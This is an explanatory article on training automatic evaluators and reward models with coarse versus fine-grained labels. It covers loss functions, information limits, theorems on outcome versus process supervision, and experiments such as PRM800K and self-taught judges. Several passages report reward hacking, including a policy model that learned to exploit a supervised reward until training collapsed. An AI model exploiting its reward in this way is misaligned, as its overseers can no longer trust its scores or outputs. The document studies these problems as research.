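# Training automatic evaluators on coarse quality labels instead of fine-grained annotation

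## What evaluators are trained on, and what makes a label coarse or fine

An automatic evaluator is a model that scores the output of other models. It is useful because language models produce far more text than people can grade. Developers train evaluators on outputs that a person, or sometimes another model, has already judged, and these judgments are called labels. A coarse label is a single judgment of a whole output, such as good or bad, pass or fail, or which of two outputs is better. Fine-grained annotation adds detail, such as separate scores for accuracy and fluency, the location of an error, or the reasons for a verdict. It takes annotators more time, and researchers disagree about whether evaluators need it.

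Evaluators have three main uses. Benchmark builders use them to measure systems, for example to rank chatbots. An evaluator can also choose among several answers from a model, so that the user sees only the one with the highest score. Finally, it can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. Mistakes are most dangerous in this third use, because training pushes the model towards whatever the evaluator overrates.

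*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines an evaluator as a function that takes instructions for judging, the original question, and one or more responses. It returns a written critique, which may be empty, and a final judgment. The judgment can be a choice between two responses, a score from 1 to 5, a verdict of correct or incorrect, or a list of faulty steps.

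### Scalar reward models and generative judges

A scalar reward model outputs one number and no text. Developers build one by adding a small linear layer to a language model to turn the model's internal representation of the last token (a word or part of a word) into a score, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. A generative judge writes an analysis and then gives a verdict or a score.

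Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, trained scalar models and generative judges on the same human preferences. On RM-Bench, a test of picking the better of two responses, the best scalar model reached 82.4% and the best generative judge 84.2%. On JudgeBench, a similar test, the figures were 73.7% and 75.1%. The judge needed over a hundred times as much computation per judgment. The two kinds started from different base models, so these differences may not be due only to the kind of evaluator.

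An evaluator's output can have a different format from its training labels. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) distinguishes pointwise evaluators, which score each response alone, from pairwise ones, which compare responses, and notes that the most common scalar model learns from pairs but scores pointwise. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a generative judge that does the same. It scores a single response from 0 to 10, although its training data contained only pairs with a known winner.

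### Four ways for a label to be fine

Suppose someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe alongside tablets for high blood pressure. Answer A states, correctly, that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken the effect of some of these tablets. It leaves out the risk to the kidneys, suggests no other painkiller, and buries the advice to ask a pharmacist after a digression. So it is accurate, incomplete and badly organised. Answer B covers more ground and reads well, but it states that ibuprofen has no effect on blood pressure, which is false. An annotator who cares most about accuracy might label answer A like this:

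| Label format | Label for answer A | Where the detail lies |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | good | nowhere |
| Comparison | better than B | nowhere |
| Comparison with strength | slightly better than B | scale levels |
| Overall score, 0 to 4 | 2 | scale levels |
| Pass or fail per dimension | accuracy pass, completeness fail, organisation fail | dimensions |
| Score per dimension, 0 to 4 | accuracy 4, completeness 1, organisation 1 | scale levels and dimensions |
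| Correct or incorrect per sentence | every sentence correct | location |
| Verdict with a reason | good: "right about blood pressure, silent on the kidneys, advice comes last" | reasons |

A label can therefore be fine in its scale levels, evaluation dimensions (aspects of quality scored separately), location (a sentence, a span of text or a step), or reasons. These properties are independent. The sentence-by-sentence verdicts are very fine in location, but they mark no errors in answer A because its flaw is an omission, which has no location. The comparison does not show that B wins on two of the three dimensions.

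Real datasets mix the four in different ways. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference chose among six strengths of preference, plus an option for "neither response is valid", and justified their choice in one or two sentences, but gave no separate scores per dimension. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each response on five dimensions (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) with five levels each, and the dataset has no reasons. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) grades answers about women's health on 23 criteria, including accuracy, completeness and communication, but 19 of the criteria allow only pass or fail. Some evaluators in mathematics learn from a verdict on every step of a solution, with only three possible verdicts per step.

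Surveys of the field also treat these properties as separate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes feedback by several attributes, including how many items the human judges at once and how much each judgment covers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts reward models by architecture, by granularity and by what the reward means. "Coarse versus fine" therefore refers to several different comparisons, so a finding that step labels help in mathematics is weak evidence that dimension scores would help with health advice.

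### How much information one label can hold

A label with *n* possible values can carry at most log₂ *n* bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A good-or-bad label therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a preference with six strengths about 2.6 bits. Scoring five dimensions on five levels each allows 3,125 combinations, or at most about 11.6 bits. Marking each of ten steps correct or incorrect gives at most 10 bits. A written reason has no such simple limit.

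Actual labels fall well short of this. Annotators rarely use all the levels equally: in HelpSteer2 the average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, so a coherence score was seldom a surprise. Dimensions also overlap. The information in a set of scores is

$$H(S_1,\dots,S_5)=H(S_1)+H(S_2\mid S_1)+\dots+H(S_5\mid S_1,\dots,S_4),$$

where $S_k$ is the score on dimension $k$, $H$ is entropy (average information in bits), and each term counts only what the earlier scores leave open. In HelpSteer2 the correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.943. If the two scores followed a joint normal distribution, which five-level ratings do only roughly, they would share about 1.6 bits out of the 2.3 that a five-level score can hold.

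Such a correlation could arise from the halo effect, in which scores on separate dimensions only reflect an overall impression, or because wrong answers really are unhelpful. Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation for HelpSteer2, because nearly all the responses were coherent, so factual accuracy did most to separate the helpful ones from the rest. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that models acting as judges also often conflate distinct criteria, such as fluency and relevance.

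Annotator noise further reduces the information in a label. If good and bad outputs are equally common and the annotator errs with probability $e$, a good-or-bad label carries $1-h(e)$ bits about the truth, where $h(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. An error rate of 10% leaves 0.53 bits, and 20% leaves 0.28. Noise also affects detailed scores, some more than others. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. In HelpSteer2, it was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity, even after the vendor and the researchers had discarded about half of all annotations.

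Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds that a label can look informative when it isn't. In the paper's model, an annotator prefers one response to another with probability $\sigma(\eta+\beta\Delta)$. Here $\Delta$ is the true difference in quality, $\beta\ge 0$ is how much attention the annotator pays to it, $\eta$ is a default leaning (towards the response on the left, say), and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. When $\beta$ and $\eta$ are both zero, the labels are coin flips, with the full 1 bit of entropy but no information about quality. An even split between annotators may therefore mean that two responses are equally good, or that the difference is large but hard to see. For example, the missing kidney warning in answer A is hard to notice for anyone who doesn't know about the risk.

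Xing also measured the information in existing data from 25 people, who made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. One choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The time people took to decide carried 0.035 bits about how much closer. The exact figures won't transfer to essays, but any single comparison should likewise carry more information about which option is better than about how much better.

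### The training objectives

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the number that a scalar reward model with parameters $\theta$ outputs. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make a loss as small as possible. For good-or-bad labels the usual loss is binary cross-entropy,

$$L_{\text{CE}}=-\big[z\log\sigma(r_\theta(x,y))+(1-z)\log(1-\sigma(r_\theta(x,y)))\big],$$

where $z$ is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. The loss is large when the model is confident and wrong. In outcome supervision $z$ describes the final result only, and a common version copies that one label onto every token of the response. In process supervision each step has its own label, and the loss adds up the same expression over the steps.

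For pairs, the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry loss, from a statistical model that dates from 1952:

$$L_{\text{BT}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one the annotator rejected (A and B in the ibuprofen case). Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what it assumes about people. Each response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses follows a logistic distribution. The probability of choosing $y_1$ over $y_2$ is then exactly $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, and fitting the model amounts to classifying pairs with cross-entropy. Sun and colleagues argue that even this is more than the job requires, because choosing the best response needs only the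 right order.

The loss contains only differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding any amount that depends on the prompt alone changes nothing. A score of 4 on one question may therefore reflect a worse answer than a score of 2 on another. Squared error does not have this freedom, because it ties the output to the annotators' scale:

$$L_{\text{SE}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat s_k(x,y)-s_k\big)^2,$$

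where $K$ is the number of dimensions, $s_k$ is the annotator's score on dimension $k$ and $\hat s_k$ is the model's prediction. With $K=1$ this fits an overall score, and with larger $K$ it gives a multi-dimensional reward model.

A generative judge has to learn to write an analysis, and annotators rarely supply a model analysis to copy. Developers instead let the judge make attempts and reward the verdict. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, describe this as the dominant approach and write the verdict-match reward as

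$$R(\tau)=\mathbf{1}[c=c^\star],$$

where $\tau$ is everything the judge wrote, $c$ is its final verdict, $c^\star$ is the label, and the reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The judge makes $M$ attempts at the same case, and each attempt $j$ with reward $R_j$ gets an advantage

$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $M$ rewards. Training then maximises the average over cases of

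$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\min\big(\varrho_jA_j,\ \text{clip}(\varrho_j,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_j\big)-\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\phi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

in the form that *FairJudge* (2026) gives. Here $\pi_\phi$ is the judge under training, with parameters $\phi$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference copy that produced the attempts. The ratio $\varrho_j$ is the probability of attempt $j$ under $\pi_\phi$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Clipping keeps that ratio within $\epsilon$ of 1, so that a single update can't move the judge too far. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, penalises distance from the reference, which $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures.

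If six of eight attempts reach the right verdict, $\mu$ is 0.75 and $s$ is 0.43, so the right attempts get an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the case contributes no learning signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures the same problem when judges supply rewards for training other models, by counting the groups in which every response gets the same reward. A continuous reward, which can take values between the extremes, can separate attempts that a 0-or-1 reward treats alike.

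Hong and colleagues point out that the verdict-match reward also gives every token in an attempt the same credit, whether the token names the criterion that decided the case or is filler. A judge that prefers answer A for its friendly tone gets the same reward as one that prefers A because B contains a false claim.

### Coarse for the annotator, or only for the learner

A label can be coarse because annotators gave only a coarse judgment, or because developers simplified a detailed annotation before training. The resulting training labels are the same, but the annotators did very different work. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the most common practice as collecting ratings or strengths of preference, then training only on which response was preferred.

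To use HelpSteer2's ratings with a method that needs pairs, Wang and colleagues took the response with the higher helpfulness score as the winner, ignored the other four dimensions, and dropped ties. This left 7,221 of roughly 10,100 training pairs. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) then published direct comparisons of the same responses, which the annotators had made right after rating them. Annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. A comparison, though coarser, can evidently capture distinctions that a five-level scale misses. In early experiments, the team also found that Bradley–Terry models trained rather poorly on pairs derived from ratings.

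Discarding the strength of a preference slightly reduces an evaluator's measured accuracy. In 2024, Wang and colleagues raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 91.5% to 92.7% by multiplying the Bradley–Terry loss by the strength (1, 2 or 3). Using the strength as a minimum gap between the two scores gave no overall gain. By 2025, the best models exceeded 95% on RewardBench. Meta used the minimum gap for Llama 2 but removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

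Collapsing fine-grained verdicts into a coarse label can make the label less reliable. WHBench turns its 23 verdicts into a weighted score and then into one of three labels, correct, partially correct or incorrect. Two language models serving as judges had a kappa of 0.538 at the level of the eight categories of criteria, but only 0.238 on the final label. Kappas on different scales are not strictly comparable, but fixed cut-offs may well explain part of the drop, since two judges whose scores differ by a few points can fall on opposite sides of a cut-off.

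If an evaluator does well on coarse labels that developers derived from careful, fine-grained ratings, that is evidence that it can learn without the detail. It does not show that one-click labels would have worked as well, because an annotator who must first rate five dimensions may reach a more considered verdict. *J1* used no annotators. Whitehouse and colleagues built 22,000 pairs by having a model answer a distorted version of the user's request, or by sampling wrong solutions to mathematics problems, so they knew in advance which response in each pair was worse.

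### How researchers measure an evaluator

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the evaluator picks the response labelled as better. Random guessing gives 50%. Because many evaluators favour whichever response comes first (or second), some benchmarks count a pair as correct only if the evaluator picks the better response in both orders, and random guessing then gives 25%.

Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items, usually the evaluator's and a human's. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Spearman's version correlates the ranks. Kendall's takes the number of pairs that both orderings rank the same way, subtracts the number they rank differently, and divides by the total number of pairs.

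ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits good-or-bad labels. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen good response scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The two responses may come from different prompts, so ROC-AUC can differ sharply from within-prompt pairwise accuracy. If a model scores the good and bad answers to one question 4 and 3, and those to another question 2 and 1, its pairwise accuracy is 100%, but its ROC-AUC is 0.75 because the good answer scored 2 ranks below the bad answer scored 3. A Bradley–Terry model can fail in this way because its loss doesn't constrain the overall level of each prompt's scores.

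How reliable an evaluator looks can depend heavily on the measure. The two WHBench judges gave the same final label to only 51.6% of responses, yet their rankings of the AI systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.916. Averaging over many responses cancels much of the noise. Judges like these are good enough to rank systems, but much less trustworthy for deciding whether a particular answer about ibuprofen is safe to show a patient.

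Faults in the labels used as the standard also affect all of these measures. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how studies had used SummEval, a benchmark of human-rated summaries, and found different definitions of "fluency" and scales of 3, 5, 10 or 100 points. They also cite work showing that when human labels are very uncertain, an evaluator's correlation with them can look higher than it should.

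## The case that coarse labels are enough

People who think coarse labels are enough argue that a language model already has concepts of quality, such as accuracy and clarity, before anyone trains it as an evaluator. Its pretraining text includes corrected homework, product reviews, arguments about code and a lot of medical writing. On this view, the labels only need to get the model to apply those concepts when it judges, and to weigh them as the developer wants.

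If this is right, the small amount of information in a coarse label matters much less. Suppose a model already has 1,000 candidate criteria and the developer wants to single out one. That takes about 10 bits, so ten error-free good-or-bad labels could be enough if each one halved the candidates. If annotators erred 20% of the time, about 36 could be enough. Real labels are far less efficient than this, but developers commonly use tens of thousands of them.

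Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, illustrate how to draw on such knowledge without labels. If a sentence about Einstein names an award, a year and a contribution, the probabilities that a language model assigns to those words measure how plausible the claim is. They argue that a model's probabilities also contain information about whether a step in a mathematical solution is correct.

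### The theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, training with one label per solution does not require vastly more labels than training with a label for each step. This holds even for long solutions, although one label on a ten-step solution doesn't show which steps deserve the credit.

They treat a solution as $T$ steps. At step $t$ the solver is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, which has a true reward $r^*(s_t,a_t)$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Someone has already collected $n$ solutions with a fixed policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$. Under process supervision the data contain the reward of every step, and under outcome supervision only the total $R$. The learner then looks for step rewards that add up to the right totals:

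$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{\text{solutions}}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)-R\Big)^2,$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of reward functions under consideration. The result is an evaluator that scores every step, although its training data contained only overall labels. A developer can fit it on half of the data, use it to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and then run any algorithm that requires step rewards.

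Whether $\hat r$ is also accurate for a new policy $\pi$ depends on coverage, which the theorem measures by

$$C(\pi)=\max_{t,s,a}\frac{d_t^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_t^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s,a)},$$

where $d_t^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi$ reaches state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. Coverage is good when $C(\pi)$ is small, so that whatever the new policy does often, the old one did reasonably often too. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ then satisfies

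$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the average true total reward under $\pi$, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the same average computed with the fitted evaluator's rewards, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor. Quadrupling the data halves the error bound.

$C(\pi)$ compares how often the new and old policies take each single step. The obvious analysis of overall labels compares how often they produce each whole solution, and that ratio can be exponentially larger. Suppose a solution has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, and the state records only the step number. The old policy chooses at random, and the new one always takes the first action. No action is more than twice as common under the new policy, so $C(\pi)=2$. But the old policy produces the new policy's solution only once in $2^{20}$ attempts, so the ratio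 for whole solutions is about a million.

Step labels do not remove the dependence on $C$, because even with them any algorithm needs, in the worst case, on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ solutions to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder statistically than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in $T$. Those factors can still be large. The $T^{3/2}$ in the error bound becomes a factor of $T^3$ in the number of solutions, which is 1,000 for ten steps. This is an upper bound, and the actual factor may be much lower.

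The proof has to deal with errors that cancel. Let $f$ be the true reward of a step minus the fitted one. Fitting the totals makes the sum of $f$ small on the old policy's solutions, but the evaluator could still overrate one step and underrate a later one by as much, and a new policy might take the overrated step without the underrated one. What helps is the Markov property: given the current state, what happens next does not depend on how the solver got there. The errors before and after a state $s_t$ are therefore independent under the old policy, and their variances add:

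$$\text{Var}[f_{\text{before}}+f_{\text{after}}\mid s_t]=\text{Var}[f_{\text{before}}\mid s_t]+\text{Var}[f_{\text{after}}\mid s_t].$$

For a state that the old policy visits often, the left side must be small because the total error is small. Both terms on the right must then be small, so every route to the state has built up about the same error and every continuation cancels about the same amount. States where this fails are rare under the old policy and at most $C$ times as common under the new one. Along almost all of the new policy's solutions, the accumulated error therefore depends only on the state reached, and the total stays small.

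However, outcome labels determine only the total score across steps. If an evaluator scored every possible third step half a point too high and every possible seventh step half a point too low, the totals would stay the same, so no amount of outcome data would reveal the mistake. The theorem supports using outcome labels to choose a policy, but not the stronger claim that they produce correct scores for individual steps.

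Jia and colleagues extend the result to pairwise comparisons of solutions, assuming the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model. The bound gains a factor of $Ve^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible total reward. This factor is about 1,200 for $V=3$. They also consider a developer who can restart a solution from the middle and see how it ends. The advantage of an action (how much better it does than the policy's average from the same state) is then a valid step reward, with the same best policy as the true reward. Some developers instead use the expected final reward after the action, which can lead to a policy that falls short of the best by a third of the maximum reward.

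How far the theorem applies to language models depends on its conditions. It assumes that the true reward is among the candidates in $\mathcal R$ and that the totals are exact, but an evaluator may be unable to represent what annotators care about, and annotators make mistakes. Coverage is a bigger problem. In the usual set-up for language models, the state is all the text so far, so the last state contains the whole solution, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering steps then amounts to covering whole solutions. In the worst case, both kinds of supervision then become equally hopeless, which is little help in choosing between them.

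The theorem also concerns the number of labels needed and assumes that the learner finds the best fit. The paper suggests that any observed gap between the two kinds of supervision comes from the algorithms. That may well be true, but a developer has to use the algorithms that exist. The result also covers only data collected in advance, and lower bounds for other settings count against outcome supervision.

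### Judges that learn from verdicts

Generative judges offer more direct evidence, because they can learn to write analyses without training on any written by an annotator. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons, using the GRPO algorithm. The judge reasons about two answers and then scores each from 1 to 10. It earns 2 points if its scores put the answers in the same order as GPT-4's, and loses 1.5 otherwise. A well-formed output earns 1 point. Matching GPT-4's scores exactly earns another point (0.6 for coming close), and a gap between the two scores at least as wide as GPT-4's earns 0.2.

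They tested the judges on PandaLM, a set of 1,000 comparisons with human labels, and measured F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale up to 100. The 7B model's score rose from 59.8 to 75.1, compared with 68.0 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, scored 72.5. The 3B judge scored 72.1, above GPT-4's 61.8.

Part of the reward came from GPT-4's numeric scores, so the judge did not learn from verdicts alone. When Chen and colleagues removed the reward terms for exact scores and for the gap, F1 fell to 70.4. About two thirds of the improvement (10.6 of 15.2 points) remained when the content reward depended only on how the judge ranked the answers. JudgeLRM is good evidence that a judge can be trained without written critiques, but its results suggest that numeric scores help.

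Xu and colleagues trained their FARE judges with a simpler method called rejection sampling. The judge attempts each case four times. The developers keep one attempt at random from those that reach the right verdict, and drop the case if none do. They fine-tune the judge on the attempts they kept, then repeat with new cases. Remedy-R, a judge of translations, also learns without annotated errors.

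FARE-20B was trained from the open model gpt-oss-20B on 2.5 million samples. Training raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 59.4% to 64.3%, counting only verdicts that hold when the two responses are swapped. J1, a 70-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement learning, scores 60.0% on the same benchmark. On When2Call, which tests whether a model should use a tool, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 76.7%. The largest gain in mathematics was on ProcessBench, which tests finding the first wrong step in a solution. The score there rose from 73.9 to 84.4, almost level with GPT-5 at 84.6.

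FARE's training data included verdicts on individual steps, as well as ratings from HelpSteer2 and similar sets, and lacked only written critiques. FARE therefore shows that judges can be trained without written critiques, but not that they can learn to locate errors from overall labels alone.

The filter is also weaker than it sounds. A judge that flipped a coin on every comparison would get at least one of four attempts right 94% of the time, so a correct verdict is poor evidence that the analysis before it was any good. The 8B version of FARE in fact did better on comparisons when the developers told it to skip the critique, averaging 69.2% instead of 66.0%. (The 20B version did much worse at finding wrong steps without its reasoning.)

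### Judges that learn without annotators

If labels only elicit what a model already knows, labeling may be unnecessary. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on Llama-3-70B-Instruct in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. To make pairs of answers with a known winner, they had a second model answer each of about 20,000 user requests and a distorted version of the same request. J1's developers later used the same method. The judge attempted each pair up to 15 times, and the researchers kept one attempt with the right verdict for fine-tuning. The judge from each round then produced the attempts for the next.

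The judge's score on RewardBench rose from 75.4 to 88.3. The usual comparison is with 85.6 for the same method on human-labelled HelpSteer2 data, but that figure comes from a single round:

| Training pairs | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed, no human labels | 75.4 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 88.3 |
| HelpSteer2, human ratings | 75.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 87.0 | – |

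After one round, the judge trained on human labels scored higher than the one trained on constructed pairs, but after four rounds it scored lower by less than a point. A scalar reward model trained on HelpSteer2 reached 88.8, slightly higher than either. Training on the constructed pairs gave much better results on hard chat questions but worse results on reasoning, where the final judge scored 81.0, compared with 85.1 for the fourth-round judge trained on HelpSteer2. On MT-Bench, agreement with people rose only slightly, from 77.8% to 78.9%.

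The constructed pairs roughly matched human labels, which was impressive in 2024. But the experiment did not compare coarse labels with fine ones, because both judges learned only which response in each pair was better. Wang and colleagues had combined HelpSteer2's five ratings into a weighted sum and used only which response had the higher sum.

In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to images, training an 11B model to judge answers about pictures. For descriptions, the model inserted errors, such as a wrong number or colour, into its own text. For questions with short answers, they took the most common of 16 attempts as the better answer and a different one as the worse. After four rounds, accuracy on VL-RewardBench had risen from 38.3% to 53.8%, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but well below GPT-4o at 62.4%.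 Pairs based on the most common answer worked better than pairs based on the known correct answer, partly because they left more usable training data.

Gadetsky and colleagues went further and did without winners and losers. They took solutions from PRM800K, a set of mathematical solutions with a human verdict on every step, and threw the verdicts away. To score a guess that step $j$ is the first wrong one, they insert a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after step $j$, and add up the log probabilities that a language model gives these signs:

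$$S(j)=\log p_j^-+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+.$$

The method scores about 13 solutions together, so that each can serve as an example for the next, and trains an evaluator to find the error positions with the highest joint score. Absurd answers, such as placing an error at the first step of every solution, also score highly, so the method penalises them.

The resulting evaluator averages 48 across the four parts of ProcessBench, compared with 37 when the same language model judges each solution separately. Human step labels still do better here. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, a smaller model specialised in mathematics and trained on the PRM800K labels scores 56.5.

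Gadetsky and colleagues reply that an evaluator can be useful without locating errors perfectly. When each evaluator chose the best of eight solutions, their evaluator's choices were correct 60.1% of the time. The choices of nine supervised evaluators were correct between 60.0% and 60.8% of the time. Two of those nine had learned implicit process rewards from outcome labels. I put little weight on this tie, because the test hardly separates good evaluators from bad ones.

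Two of the supervised models, Math-Shepherd and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 31.5 and 73.5 on ProcessBench, yet led to nearly the same share of correct answers, 60.4% and 60.6%.

Gadetsky and colleagues also tested their unsupervised evaluator in reinforcement learning. They trained a supervised counterpart on PRM800K's human verdicts and used each evaluator as the only reward for training other models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to exploit the supervised reward, and its training collapsed within 50 iterations, but training with the unsupervised reward ran to the end. Both rewards eventually failed for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the supervised one after about 30 iterations and the unsupervised one after about 100. Detailed human labels evidently don't guarantee a more robust reward, although the reason for the difference is still unclear.

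The clearest case for elicitation comes from Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. They left a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, unchanged and trained only a linear head, a weighted sum of the model's internal values. For the smallest model, the head has 2,048 weights. The training data paired captions from the web with altered copies, for example changing a red fence to a blue one. On top of the 32B model, the head beat GPT-4o, by then an old model, by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench. A few thousand weights can't hold much knowledge about pictures, so nearly all of it must have been in the model already. They used labelled data only to choose which layer to use as the head's input. In one test, the chosen layer scored 5.8 points higher than the last layer.

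### Whether the detail was really unnecessary

The starting models may have learned their concepts of quality from detailed supervision that others provided, so these results don't show that fine-grained annotation is unnecessary. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned before it was trained to judge using its own outputs, and Wang and colleagues say that their method depends on a starting model that is already reasonably aligned with human preferences. JudgeLRM was trained on GPT-4's scores. FARE-8B started from a base model, but it was first trained on judgments generated by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

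Gadetsky and colleagues state that the post-training of their starting model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, used no correctness labels on reasoning steps. That makes mathematics the best case for the view that coarse labels are enough, though pretraining text may still contain many worked solutions with corrections. None of these experiments compares starting models that differ only in whether they received detailed supervision, so they can't settle where the models' concepts came from. The answer matters little to a developer who can download a capable model, but a great deal to anyone deciding whether the field as a whole can stop collecting detailed annotation.

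The other difficulty is that constructed pairs contain information that the label does not. Suppose someone changes one sentence in answer A, about ibuprofen, so that it denies any effect on blood pressure. "The original is better" is still a 1-bit label, but the two texts differ only in the accuracy of that sentence, so the pair shows where the error is and what kind it is. The same label on answers A and B shows neither, because they differ in accuracy, coverage and organisation. Whoever designs the alterations therefore supplies some of the information that a fine-grained annotator would.

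The choice of alterations affects how well the judge performs. Wang and colleagues' judge scored 83.8 on RewardBench when the worse answers in its training data responded to a different request, and 80.7 when they came from a model asked for a bad answer. Lin and colleagues planted errors that resembled hallucinations (claims about things that aren't in the picture), and their judge improved from 30.4% to 51.4% at spotting hallucinations. On safety, for which they had built no pairs, it went from 31.7% to 32.9%.

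Li and colleagues divided their altered captions into two groups, according to whether another model, CLIP, could detect the change, and trained one head on each. The two heads had similar accuracy on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. They trained another head on pairs in which a caption by a person was labeled better and a model's caption of the same image was labeled worse. Like most pairs that annotators see, these differed in author, length and style as well as in accuracy. This head scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, worse than guessing, and when choosing among a model's captions, it picked ones with more hallucinations.

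## The case that fine-grained annotation is needed

People who think evaluators need fine-grained annotation argue that an overall label doesn't show what was wrong with a response or where. An evaluator can therefore fit the labels using any cue that correlates with them, such as length or tone. The head trained on pairs of human and machine captions probably learned a difference in style this way.

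Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) make this point about long texts in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, where a preference doesn't show which parts of a text influenced the annotator. They add that people struggle to compare two outputs reliably when each has a different mix of faults, as answers A and B about ibuprofen do.

Some advocates of fine-grained annotation claim only that coarse labels waste annotators' effort, and their evidence is mostly experimental. Others make the stronger claim, based on mathematical arguments, that no realistic number of coarse labels would be enough for some tasks.

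### Step labels in mathematics

The best-known experiment is in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023). A team at OpenAI asked people to mark each step of a model's solutions to problems from MATH, a hard mathematics benchmark, as positive, negative or neutral. This produced PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The team then fine-tuned two evaluators from the base version of GPT-4, one on the step labels and the other only on whether each solution reached the right final answer.

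Each evaluator chose among as many as 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH test problems. The process-supervised evaluator scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. It chose correctly 78.2% of the time, a strong result in 2023, although leading models now solve nearly all of MATH. The outcome-supervised evaluator did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, process supervision scored 72.9%, outcome supervision 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

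Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison wasn't fair. The annotators mostly labeled wrong solutions that an earlier evaluator had rated highly, because those are the most informative to label. The outcome-supervised evaluator learned from a random sample about ten times as large. Checking final answers also gives a positive label to a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning.

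To remove these differences, the team used the large process-supervised evaluator to label solutions for training much smaller ones. It labelled the same solutions in two ways, either step by step or as a whole. The team made a third set of labels by checking only the final answers. The small evaluators trained on between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and were then tested on choosing the best of 500 solutions. Those trained on step labels did best at every training set size. Whole-solution labels from the large evaluator also worked better than final-answer checks, so part of the original gap probably came from wrong labels rather than coarse ones.

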